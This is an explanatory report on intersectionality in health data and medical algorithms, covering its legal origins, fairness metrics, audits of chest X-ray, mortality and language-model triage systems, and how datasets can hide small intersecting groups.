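# Intersectionality in health data and algorithms: how it is put into practice and what it changes in model fairness

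## What is intersectionality, and what does it ask of health data and algorithms?

Intersectionality is a framework for studying how racism, sexism, poverty and other systems of disadvantage act together on people's lives. Its central claim is that separate figures on Black people and on women, for example, cannot show the situation of Black women. The idea comes from Black feminist thought and American law, and public health researchers later took it up. Researchers now also apply it to medical algorithms, where the worry is that a model may perform equally well for men and women, and for Black and white patients, but still perform poorly for Black women. Scholars dispute exactly what the term covers, but *Can intersectionality help with understanding and tackling health inequalities?* (Holman, Salway and colleagues, 2021) reports general agreement that categories such as race, class and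 gender are "reciprocally constructing phenomena", meaning that what being a woman involves, for instance, depends partly on race, and vice versa.

### The General Motors case

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which examined lawsuits that Black women had brought under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued the carmaker and their union over a "last hired, first fired" rule at an assembly plant in St. Louis. The rule put Black women among the first to lose their jobs in a recession because the plant had hired almost none of them until recently. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed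 one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 it cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

The women had already lost in the district court, where Judge Wangelin (1976), in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, reopened the question on the court's own initiative and decided the case by summary judgment, without a trial. In the passages that Crenshaw quotes, the court allowed a claim of race discrimination or of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", and worried about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The court reasoned that because General Motors had hired women before 1964, the seniority rule had no earlier sex discrimination to carry forward,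 but those women were white. It considered the race claim viable but wanted to merge it with another suit against the company, and dismissed it when the judge in that suit refused.

The appeal judges did "not subscribe entirely" to this reasoning. They upheld part of the result on other grounds and reversed the rest, and Crenshaw notes that other courts held that Title VII protects Black women. The case is therefore weak evidence of what American law settled on. Crenshaw uses it to show a habit of thought she calls the single-axis framework. Courts looked at one attribute at a time, so white women's experience set the standard for sex discrimination and Black men's experience set the standard for race discrimination.

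She compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an injury may come from one direction or from several at once. Black women may face the same discrimination as white women, the same as Black men, both together, or something particular to them that is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". This position is broader than her slogan that the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism. Data showing that two disadvantages simply add up would therefore not refute the broader position.

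In another of her cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the plaintiff complained of discrimination as a Black woman. The court would not let her represent all women at the company or rely on statistics about them. She was left with statistics on Black women alone, who were so few that promoting two of them to supervisor would have brought the group up to its expected share. The court was unwilling to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. The statistics most relevant to her complaint were also the weakest evidence, and health researchers face the same difficulty whenever they divide patients into small groups.

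### Black feminist roots and the move into public health

Crenshaw named an idea that Black feminists had been developing for years. The Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group that began meeting in Boston in 1974, worked on sterilization abuse, abortion rights and health care well before epidemiologists used the word "intersectionality". The *Combahee River Collective Statement*, written by three of its members (Smith, Smith and Frazier, 1977), described the major systems of oppression as "interlocking" and identified a racial-sexual oppression that is "neither solely racial nor solely sexual". Its example was the rape of Black women by white men as a weapon of political repression. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins later used the phrase "matrix of domination" to describe how such systems jointly order a society. *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*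 (Turcios, Smith and Boyd, 2025) credits Collins with extending the analysis beyond race, gender and class to sexuality and nation.

Mainstream public health was late to take up intersectionality. When *The Problem With the Phrase Women and Minorities* (Bowleg, 2012) made the case for it, a search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, had recently found 49 records for "intersectionality", none of them in a mainstream public health journal. The phrase in the title, common in US research policy, treats women and minorities as two separate populations and leaves no obvious place for women who are also minorities.

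Her most telling evidence concerns infant deaths. More education usually goes with better health. Yet in 2005, babies born to Black women with more than 13 years of education died at almost three times the rate of babies born to white women, and historically the rate for highly educated Black women has exceeded that for white women with less education. Separate tables of infant deaths by race and by education would hide this, and a reader would reasonably conclude from them that schooling protects Black mothers about as well as anyone else.

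### Identity and the system behind it

Bowleg's definition links the identities of individuals to systems at the level of society, such as sexism, racism and heterosexism, that attach consequences to those identities. In her example, a middle-class Latina lesbian has a bad experience at her doctor's office, largely because of how clinics and the wider society treat people like her.

Health records describe individuals but hold almost nothing about the social inequalities that affect them. A field that reads "Black" or "female" describes a person, sometimes only as a clerk saw them, and stands in for exposures that nobody measured, such as a landlord's refusal, a badly funded local hospital or a doctor who discounts reports of pain. If an analyst finds that Black women fare worse after surgery, treating these categories as the cause is a mistake that encourages a biological explanation when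 the evidence may point to the hospitals that treat them. Agénor (2020), in *Future Directions for Incorporating Intersectionality Into Quantitative Population Health Research*, observes that most quantitative studies in this area have examined multiple identities rather than the social inequalities behind them, and critics say that a list of subgroups leaves out the theory altogether.

Intersectionality is hard to apply to data partly because it does not specify variables. Bowleg declines to call it a theory in the usual scientific sense because it has no core elements for researchers to measure and test. Every statistical version therefore depends on how a researcher interprets the framework.

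### How researchers judge a clinical prediction model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or learned algorithm that estimates a patient's chance of having a diagnosis or suffering some outcome. Most give this chance as a percentage, and a hospital picks a threshold above which the model flags a patient for attention.

Suppose a hospital runs such a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. If the model flags 80 of those 100, its sensitivity, or true-positive rate, is 80%. The other 20 are false negatives, so the false-negative rate, or miss rate, is 20%. If the model also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, its false-positive rate is 10%. Lowering the threshold can raise both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and never lowers either, so the hospital may miss fewer cases but get more false alarms.

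A model is well calibrated if its risk estimates match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

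A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Halving every predicted risk ruins calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. Similarly, a model may rank Black women correctly within their group but understate the risk of all of them. A hospital that applies one threshold to all patients will then miss more of these women.

### Equal on every attribute, unequal in combination

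Simple arithmetic can reproduce the single-axis problem if we count the patients a model misses in four groups of 100 sick patients each.

| Sick patients missed | Men | Women | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Black | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| White and Black | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Men, women, white patients and Black patients are marginal groups, each defined by one attribute alone. All four have a miss rate of 20%, so an auditor who checked sex and race separately would find no gap. The inner cells are intersectional groups, each defined by a combination of attributes. The miss rate is 10% for white men and Black women and 30% for white women and Black men, a gap of 20 percentage points.

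In this version, Black women are among the better-served groups. If the model instead missed 30 Black women and 30 white men, and only 10 people in each of the other groups, the marginal rates would all still be 20%. The marginal rates therefore don't show that the model does worse for some groups, or which groups those are.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named the problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their example is a classifier that labels people positive only if they are Black men or white women. Half of all men, half of all women, half of Black people and half of white people get the positive label, but no Black woman does. "Gerrymandering" comes from politics, where mapmakers draw electoral districts that look fair but systematically favour one party (*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). The algorithmic kind can happen without anyone intending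 it, and Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real datasets.

Exact cancellation like that in the table is contrived, but an overall rate can hide a small group's results without it. If a model misses 18 of 180 sick white women and 10 of 20 sick Black women, its miss rate for all the women together is 14%. That might not raise concern, even though the model has missed half of the sick Black women.

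Researchers separate two standards. Marginal fairness compares groups on one attribute at a time. Intersectional fairness, as *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) puts it, covers all the intersections of those groups, such as white women older than 60. Formal definitions differ in which quantity has to be equal, but for rates like these, fairness across intersectional groups guarantees fairness on each single attribute, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out. In the table, the miss rate for women is an average of the rates for white women and Black women, so if all the inner cells are equal, the margins must be equal too, but the margins can also be equal when the cells are not.

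The stronger standard is harder to meet because the number of groups grows quickly with each added attribute. Five two-valued attributes make 32 combined groups, and ten make 1,024, which is more than the number of sick patients in the example above.

### Four decisions

Intersectionality affects four decisions in building health datasets and clinical models: what to record, how to analyse groups, what to require of a model, and who decides these things.

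An attribute has to be recorded before anyone can analyse it. Bowleg's minimum list is race, ethnicity, age, socioeconomic status, gender (with categories that fit transgender people), sexual identity, sexual behaviour and disability. Practice has fallen well short of that. *Using an intersectionality approach to transform health services for overlooked healthcare users* (Mothupi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) cites a count from November 2022 in which only 85 of 206 countries reported confirmed covid-19 cases by sex, which is just one attribute and about the easiest to collect. The choice of category also matters. Early in the HIV epidemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned that prevention messages for gay and bisexual men were not reaching Black and Latino men who had sex with men but did not call themselves gay or bisexual, so it changed its surveillance category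 from an identity to a behaviour.

Analysts can treat a marginal group as one population or examine differences within it. Mothupi and colleagues describe pandemic relief in southern Rajasthan, India, where policies that considered women's needs at all assumed every woman had the same needs. These policies did not adequately reach some migrant women and households headed by women. Examining differences within a group brings back Moore's difficulty, because each estimate is based on fewer people.

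What to require of a model depends partly on how fairness is measured. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026) reports an audit of two clinical prediction tasks, using data from All of Us, a large US research programme. One task was to predict the two-year risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In both tasks, the audit found patterns that checking one attribute at a time would have missed. The largest gaps were in sensitivity. False-positive rates were extremely low in every group and hardly differed, so a hospital that required only equal false-positive rates would have found little wrong. The audit also suggested that the gaps arose from wider relationships in the data rather than from the models' direct use of demographic characteristics. This fits the distinction between an identity and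 the system behind it, but the models still miss patients, whatever the cause. Requirements can also go beyond equal error rates. Cava Lab's *Translating Intersectionality to Fair Machine Learning* (2023), a summary of a commentary led by the researcher Elle Lett, argues that machine learning may be unsuitable for some uses if the data cannot sufficiently represent marginalized groups.

The people with most at stake in these choices often have no part in making them. Community health workers in Brazil are predominantly Black, female and working-class. Mothupi and colleagues recount that early covid-19 planning effectively left these workers out, and that they ended up with less protective equipment, training and testing. Dinh, St Louis and colleagues (2026), who included two transplant patients as partners in their review of the field, *Intersectionality in AI and Machine Learning for Health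 Care*, write that it is unknown how much patients take part in medical AI projects.

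## Where have medical algorithms failed people in intersecting groups?

Audits of medical algorithms have often found some of the highest error rates in combined groups, such as Black women or young patients on public insurance. The main examples concern chest X-rays, care near the end of life, and large language models (the technology behind chatbots). Most of these audits show that a combined group fared worse than the average patient, but few show that it fared worse than its separate attributes would predict. Researchers often present the first result as if it were the second.

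Suppose a model misses 10% of sick white men, 15% of sick white women and 20% of sick Black men. Being a woman adds 5 percentage points to the miss rate and being Black adds 10, so if the effects are additive, the model misses 25% of sick Black women. They are then the worst-served group, but separate checks on sex and race would have pointed to the problem. If the model instead misses 35%, the extra 10 points are an interaction, which the separate effects do not explain. The model harms Black women in both cases, but checking one attribute at a time is more likely to overlook the interaction.

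The widest gap between combined groups is always at least as large as the gap between men and women, because the rates for men and women are averages of the combined groups' rates. A wider gap between combined groups therefore does not prove an interaction. To find one, a reader needs the rates for all four groups, and many studies compare only two.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) drew the most attention to the problem in medical imaging. The researchers trained neural networks on three public collections of X-rays, separately and combined: 371,858 images from a Boston hospital, 223,648 from Stanford and 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each network learned to predict a list of conditions, plus a "no finding" label for patients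 with none of them. The researchers were concerned about triage, because if a hospital used such a model to decide whom a doctor sees first, a sick patient labelled "no finding" would go to the back of the queue.

The researchers measured how often sick patients in each group were labeled "no finding" and called this the underdiagnosis rate. They describe it as a false-positive rate because "no finding" is the label the model predicts, but it measures how often the model missed disease. The networks received only the images, not the patients' race, sex or insurance, and the same threshold applied to everyone.

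Only the Boston data recorded race and insurance. In that data, the model missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and most often in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe these biases as "compounded", but the comparisons fit an additive pattern just as well. Comparing Hispanic women with white women shows an ethnic gap among women. An interaction would mean that this gap differs from the one among men, which the study did not test. The three worst-served groups all consist of patients under 20, who already had a high miss rate overall. The researchers also report that the effects were "not consistently worse in the smallest intersectional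 groups", which is evidence against a simple rule that the model fails most on groups with the fewest patients in its training data.

The evidence that the errors ran in one direction is stronger. The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, so the model erred towards labelling these patients healthy. If it were merely less accurate for them, it would probably have made more of both errors. Another measure reversed some of the results, and an auditor who looked only at it would have concluded that the model favoured women and the young. Among patients whom the model labelled healthy, the share who were ill was lower for women than for men, and lower for young people than for older ones. Young patients were less often ill to begin with, so a "healthy" label was more often right for them.

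The labels are a weakness of the audit. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether the software worked equally well for every group. If radiologists had overlooked disease in some Black patients, the dataset would list those patients as healthy, and the audit would count the model as correct when it made the same mistake. The pattern also did not hold in the NIH data, where men and patients over 80 had the highest miss rates. However, the estimate for patients over 80 rested on only 37 images, and NIH doctors admit patients according to the diseases they are studying.

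### A newer X-ray model against three radiologists

Later systems, called vision-language models, learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, so nobody has to label each image with a diagnosis. A user can ask about a condition in words. In theory, these models are less likely to learn errors from human labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one called CheXzero on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

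The study compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on 666 images from Stanford. The model had an AUROC between 0.917 and 0.938 for three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, and diagnosed them about as well as the radiologists or better. Yet its miss rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. If the X-rays of some groups were harder to read, one would expect the radiologists to show similar gaps. This comparison is the study's main advance on the 2021 work.

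The evidence about combined groups is weaker. Yang and colleagues compared women with men, Black patients with white patients, and Black women with white men. The last comparison changes both sex and race, so it includes both of the other gaps and would be expected to show the largest gap even without any interaction. In the example at the start of this section, a purely additive pattern gives a gap of 5 points for sex, 10 for race, and 15 between white men and Black women. The study also reports a P value of about 10⁻²⁰⁶ for one such comparison, but this apparently comes from resampling the same 666 images 1,000 times, so it reflects the number of resamples more than the number of patients.

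Small numbers are less of a concern in the Boston collection, where the researchers had 25,350 images of women aged 18 to 40 and 29,209 of women over 80. The model's underdiagnosis rate was around 20 percentage points higher for the younger women than for the older women. It also missed disease more often in Black women, but, as in 2021, some of the widest gaps involved age.

Yang and colleagues suspect that demographic information encoded by the model contributes to the bias. A simple classifier could identify Black women from the model's internal representation of an X-ray with an AUROC of 0.83, while the radiologists identified race barely better than chance. This makes the explanation plausible but does not establish it, because a model can encode a patient's sex without using it for a diagnosis. Learning from reports did not clearly solve the problem either. CheXzero had smaller gaps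 than a conventionally trained model on the Boston data but generally larger ones on the other four datasets.

### Who gets a conversation about the end of life

Advance care planning means talking with seriously ill patients about the care they would want as they approach death. To decide which patients to talk to, hospitals can use a model that estimates each patient's risk of dying within a year. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit of two such models at Stanford. One came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, and Stanford built the other.

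Lu and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care, because waiting to see who died would have taken too long. If a clinician answered "no," the researchers counted the patient as one the model should flag. In the cancer ward, two doctors judged patients over 150 hospital encounters, and the Epic model flagged 28 of the 105 they considered high risk, a sensitivity of 27%. Unusually, the researchers published the counts behind every rate, so readers can check the sample size for each finding.

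| High-risk encounters in the cancer ward | Flagged by the Epic model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 28 of 105 | 27% |
| Hispanic patients with race recorded as "Other" | 2 of 22 | 9% |
| Women in that group | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Men in that group | 0 of 13 | 0% |

Ethnicity alone revealed most of the failure for Hispanic men, since sensitivity was 9% for Hispanic patients and 27% overall. Lu and colleagues write, however, that they would not have recognized the failure by looking at sex or ethnicity alone. The combined analysis added that the two Hispanic patients flagged were both women. If the two flags had fallen at random among the 22 encounters, both would have gone to women about 16% of the time. Some patients appear more than once because they returned to hospital, so there may be fewer than 22 separate people.

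Calibration gives somewhat better evidence of an interaction. In the ward as a whole, the doctors identified 3 times as many high-risk patients as the model's probabilities implied. Among Hispanic patients with race recorded as "Other", the ratio was 5.2 for women and 9.0 for men, although the model showed no significant difference by sex overall. But the confidence intervals overlap slightly (3.6 to 7.4 for the women and 6.9 to 11.8 for the men).

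According to the audit's summary, both models had low sensitivity for these men. For the Stanford model, this finding is based on two high-risk men in general hospital medicine, neither of whom it flagged. The problem did not appear in the cancer ward. The researchers treat results from fewer than ten patients as inconclusive.

A less publicized result is that clinicians considered 33 of 64 non-Hispanic white women in general hospital medicine to be high risk, while the Epic model's probabilities for them added up to only 9. The ratio was 3.7, compared with 2.5 for all patients. Neither women nor non-Hispanic white patients as a whole stood out significantly, as one would expect with an interaction. This finding is based on more patients than the one about Hispanic men, and it concerns a group that few auditors would think to check. But the audit examined dozens of groups, and some will stand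 out by chance.

All these results depend on clinicians' judgement. In earlier studies that Lu and colleagues cite, the surprise question identified from 12% to 93% of the patients who died within a year. The Epic model may have underestimated the risk to Hispanic men, or the two doctors may have overestimated it. The researchers think the first explanation is more likely but acknowledge that they cannot be certain without data on actual deaths.

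### Predicting deaths in intensive care

*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that used intensive-care records from a US hospital to predict, from patients' first 48 hours, which of them would die there. It scored the model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the model finds most of the patients who die without flagging many who survive. The score was 0.61 for all patients, 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. These figures allow a rough check of whether the shortfalls for women and for Black patients add up to the shortfall for Black women.

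Women scored 0.04 below the overall figure and Black patients 0.16 below it. Adding these gaps predicts a score of about 0.41 for Black women, but their actual score was 0.36. This may be an interaction between race and sex, though there are two reasons for doubt. Roller and colleagues found a significant gap between Black and white patients but not between women and men, and they did not report a test for Black women. The score also tends to fall when deaths are rarer, even if the model ranks patients equally well, and 9% of Black patients died, compared with 13% overall. On AUROC, which does not depend on the death rate in this way, Black patients scored 0.86, compared with 0.89 for everyone. Hispanic patients had the highest scores on both measures, so the model did not always perform worse for minority groups.

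*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) examined a model predicting glaucoma surgery and found wider gaps when patients were grouped by both race and gender than by either alone. However, these gaps were consistent with chance once the analysis accounted for patients' other characteristics.

### Language models and a patient's stated identity

Researchers usually test large language models by writing a medical case, changing only the description of the patient, and checking whether the model's advice changes. Because the symptoms stay the same, any consistent change must come from the description. This method shows how a model responds to a label such as "Black" or "unhoused", but not how often it makes mistakes with real patients from those groups, whose records may differ in many other ways.

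For *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) created 500 emergency cases, each in a neutral version and in 23 versions that added a patient identity. They asked nine models how urgent each case was, what tests to run, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. The published version, summarized in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), expanded the study to 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million responses.

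The largest differences were in mental health recommendations. In the earlier version, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as unhoused than when it stated no identity. Differences in urgency were much smaller. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, gave Black patients an urgency score only 2.7% higher than patients with no stated identity. The models also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 overview, the published patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

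These headline results compare patients given one identity label at a time with a patient given none. They are good evidence that the models responded to identity, but they cannot show whether a Black unhoused patient fared worse than expected from the separate effects of each label. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 evaluation of three Chinese models, also reported its findings separately for sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance.

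In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (June 2026), Lee, Shang and colleagues took 205 real emergency patients from a public dataset and gave each one 12 identities, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories. After they removed patients with mostly missing data, 2,280 scenarios remained. Seven models rated the urgency of each scenario from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (not urgent).

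In Lee and colleagues' most prominent example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women an average triage level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, rating the women as more urgent. They call this difference "nearly a full triage level", though it is about two-thirds of one. Their test labelled "sex × race" checked only whether the combined groups differed at all, although that notation usually denotes an interaction.

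Their published averages allow a direct check. For each racial group, the additive prediction for women is the men's average plus the difference between the averages for white women and white men. The table compares this prediction with the actual average for GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Lower numbers mean higher priority.

| Women | GPT-4o mini, predicted | GPT-4o mini, actual | Claude 3 Sonnet, predicted | Claude 3 Sonnet, actual |
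|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.90 | 2.79 |
| Asian | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 2.64 |
| Black | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.62 | 2.52 |
| Hispanic | 2.55 | 2.80 | 2.83 | 2.55 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 2.26 | 2.38 | 2.76 | 2.60 |

With GPT-4o mini, all five groups of women received less priority than the separate effects predict, including the group in the prominent example. With Claude 3 Sonnet, all five received more. The clearest case is Asian women. Claude 3 Sonnet gave Asian men the same average priority as white men and white women only slightly more, but it gave Asian women almost half a level more. An auditor who compared white men with white women and with Asian men would have found almost no difference. However, all five predictions for each model use the same white averages, so an error in those averages would shift all five results, and the paper gives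 no margins of error for these differences.

The direction of the bias is also unexpected because, as Lee and colleagues note, models often favoured groups that tend to receive worse care in practice. They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected. By their averages, white men were the least preferred group in three of the seven models, including one tie with Asian men, although they write that this was true of all the models.

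Two of the seven models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini, showed no significant difference by sex, race or their combination. Asking other models to reason step by step before answering reduced the differences. In GPT-4o mini, the gap between white men and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women fell from 0.66 to about 0.2. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so these results may not hold for the systems that patients and doctors use at the end of 2026.

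Another 2026 study suggests that identity still affected the advice of at least some models. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave 12 models 100 invented emergency cases of dizziness, each in a neutral form and with 33 patient descriptions. Across 2.04 million responses, mental health referrals were 12.2 percentage points lower for Black transgender women. In the earlier work by Omar and colleagues, by contrast, several models referred transgender patients more often. Showing an interaction would also require the figures for Black patients who are not transgender and for transgender women who are not Black.

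## What must a health dataset record for intersecting groups to be visible?

To show how an intersectional group fares, a dataset must record, for each person, every attribute that defines the group, in categories that do not merge the group with others. It must also record an outcome that means the same thing for everyone. Groups can become impossible to identify at any point between registration at a clinic and the final research file. A hypothetical patient, a deaf Black Hispanic woman on Medicaid who arrives at an American hospital, illustrates where this can happen.

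### From the front desk to the research file

If a registration form doesn't ask about disability, a patient's deafness may appear only in a doctor's note, so researchers can't easily count deaf patients or any group that combines deafness with another characteristic. Sometimes the data exist but nobody publishes them. Mothupi and colleagues report that only 39 of 206 countries had recently broken down Covid-19 deaths by sex. Breakdowns of cases were more common but still patchy.

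The clerk who fills in these fields may ask the patient, or may look at her and choose a category, perhaps entering "Black" and leaving Hispanic origin blank. The patient's answer describes her identity, while the clerk's guess describes how a stranger sees her, which can matter more for how staff treat her. If a dataset mixes answers and guesses without marking which is which, it is a poor record of both identity and perception.

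Errors in recording patients' group membership distort the data most for small groups. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 white patients and 100 Native American patients, and staff mistakenly record 1% of the white patients as Native American. The file then lists 200 Native American patients, half of whom are white, and any real difference between the two groups looks half as large. If staff instead recorded 1% of the Native American patients as white, they would misclassify one patient, and the comparison would hardly change.

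Research teams also recode what hospitals recorded. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) used the records of 129,633 Stanford inpatients. It classed anyone with Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic and used recorded race only for everyone else. This simplifies the analysis by putting each person in one category. But a Black Hispanic woman no longer counts as Black, so the recoded data can't be used to compare Black Hispanic women with other Black women.

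Some research datasets leave out smaller groups. *Write It Like You See It* (2022), a study of racial differences in clinical notes, used data on 28,032 patients from MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records, and 29,807 from Columbia. Both cohorts include only Black and white patients, so the results don't cover Asian or Native American patients, or subgroups such as Asian or Native American women.

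A patient's details may be in separate files. Her insurer holds her claims, and a disability agency may have a record of her deafness. To combine these files, researchers need a shared identification number or a match on details such as name and date of birth. Without a link, they may be able to calculate outcomes for Black women from one file and for deaf people from another, but these results are not enough to determine outcomes for deaf Black women. Matching also tends to fail more often for people who move, change their names or have names that clerks spell in several ways, so the people missing from the linked data are not a random sample.

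### How quickly the groups multiply

A dataset with five ethnic groups, two sexes and three types of insurance has 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combined groups. Adding a disability question with four levels raises this to 30 × 4 = 120. With 12,000 patients, the average combined group shrinks from 400 patients to 100. If 5% of patients have the outcome, the average number with the outcome in each combined group falls from 20 to 5.

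Groups differ in size, so the smallest cells are much smaller than average. In the MIMIC cohort, only 275 patients paid for their own care. About 10% of the cohort was Black and 44% was female. If those proportions also held among the self-paying patients, about 12 of them were Black women. A four-level disability question would split those 12 into groups of three on average, too few for any useful estimate.

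These numbers are a reason to analyze the data carefully, but a weak reason to record less of it. Analysts can merge detailed categories later, but they can't recover detail that was never recorded. A better reason to keep the form short is that each question takes time and may lead some patients to stop answering.

### Broad categories change the findings

American health records often group Indian and Chinese patients together as "Asian". In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) tested whether this hides differences in how well models work. They used 418,000 emergency department visits to compare five risk scores across 26 detailed groups. Performance varied significantly within the broad racial groups, often more than between them. The study did not look at combinations of race with other attributes, but a label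 such as "Asian women" can hide the same kind of difference.

The choice of categories can also affect whether an interaction appears. Lam, Koay and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional relationships between age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and experience of racism*, used a 2021 UK survey of 14,043 people, 65% of whom reported experiencing racism. The researchers grouped respondents by sex, age, UK nationality and ethnicity, and ran the analysis once with 21 ethnic categories and once with five: white, Black, Asian, mixed and other.

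The five-category version hid some badly affected groups. Gypsies and Travellers made up 4% of the white category (251 people). Their odds of having experienced racism (the chance that they had, divided by the chance that they had not) were 19 times those of white British people, after adjustment for sex, age and nationality. The odds were 43 times as high for Black Caribbean people and 20 times as high for Black African people, but a short form would group both as "Black". The "other" category is especially hard to interpret. Of its 1,087 members, 672 were Jewish and only 149 were Arab, so a result for the whole category is weak evidence about Arab respondents.

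An additive model accounted for 77% of the variation between groups when there were five ethnic categories and 93% when there were 21. Part of the apparent interaction with five categories probably came from combining groups with different experiences under one label. For example, the full five-category model estimated that 95.8% of Black women aged 18 to 30 with UK nationality had experienced racism, while the separate effects alone predicted 91.2%, a gap of 4.6 percentage points. With 21 categories, the gap for Black Caribbean women of the same age and nationality was only 1.5 points.

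Lam and colleagues favour finer categories because these describe disadvantage better. Their results also suggest that some interactions in studies with broad categories would have been smaller if researchers had measured ethnicity in more detail. The study's outcome was experience of racism, which limits its use as evidence about health. The researchers also did not weight the sample to match the UK population, so the percentages describe only the participants.

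### "Unknown" and missing answers

In the Stanford data, a small group of patients with "unknown" race had an elevated death rate. One plausible reason is that staff cannot ask unconscious patients their race. A researcher who drops these patients removes a high-mortality group from the study.

Missing data is especially a problem for intersectional analyses because they need several attributes for each person. If each of five attributes is missing for 5% of patients, and the gaps are independent, dropping everyone with a gap removes about 23% of the sample. Some groups may also be more likely to be dropped than others. Lam and colleagues excluded 172 participants who preferred not to say whether they were UK nationals, and migrants who fear the authorities may be among the most likely to refuse such a question.

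Instead of dropping people with missing answers, researchers can estimate those answers from the rest of the record, a method called imputation. This usually assumes that people who did not answer resemble people with similar records who did. The assumption is least safe when people withhold an answer because of what the answer is. Forms can help by separating "declined to answer", "not asked" and "none of these", since each needs a different remedy. Under recommendations such as STANDING Together, dataset builders should also document the gaps in their data.

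### When the outcome itself is biased

Complete demographic fields do not help much if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what a hospital wants to know. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Hospitals used it to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complex health needs. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

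The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than their health warranted. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

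In a simulation that gave places to sicker patients, the share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Changing the predicted outcome in this way reduced the bias by 84%, with no new information about anyone's race.

An audit that used cost as the correct answer would have found little wrong with the original algorithm, even if it had divided patients into 120 groups and checked cost predictions in each. The study mainly compared two groups defined by race alone, so it does not show whether cost understated need more for Black women than for Black men. To find out, researchers would need a measure of health that does not depend on how much care a patient managed to get. Even counts of chronic illness depend on care, because a doctor has to diagnose an illness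 before it enters the record.

### Privacy and the smallest groups

The detail that makes a small group visible also makes its members easier to identify. If a county health report lists one Native American woman over 75 with HIV, her neighbours may work out who she is and learn her diagnosis. Disclosure can be especially harmful to people in rare groups, for example if an employer learns that a patient is transgender, or if the authorities use the data to find an undocumented migrant.

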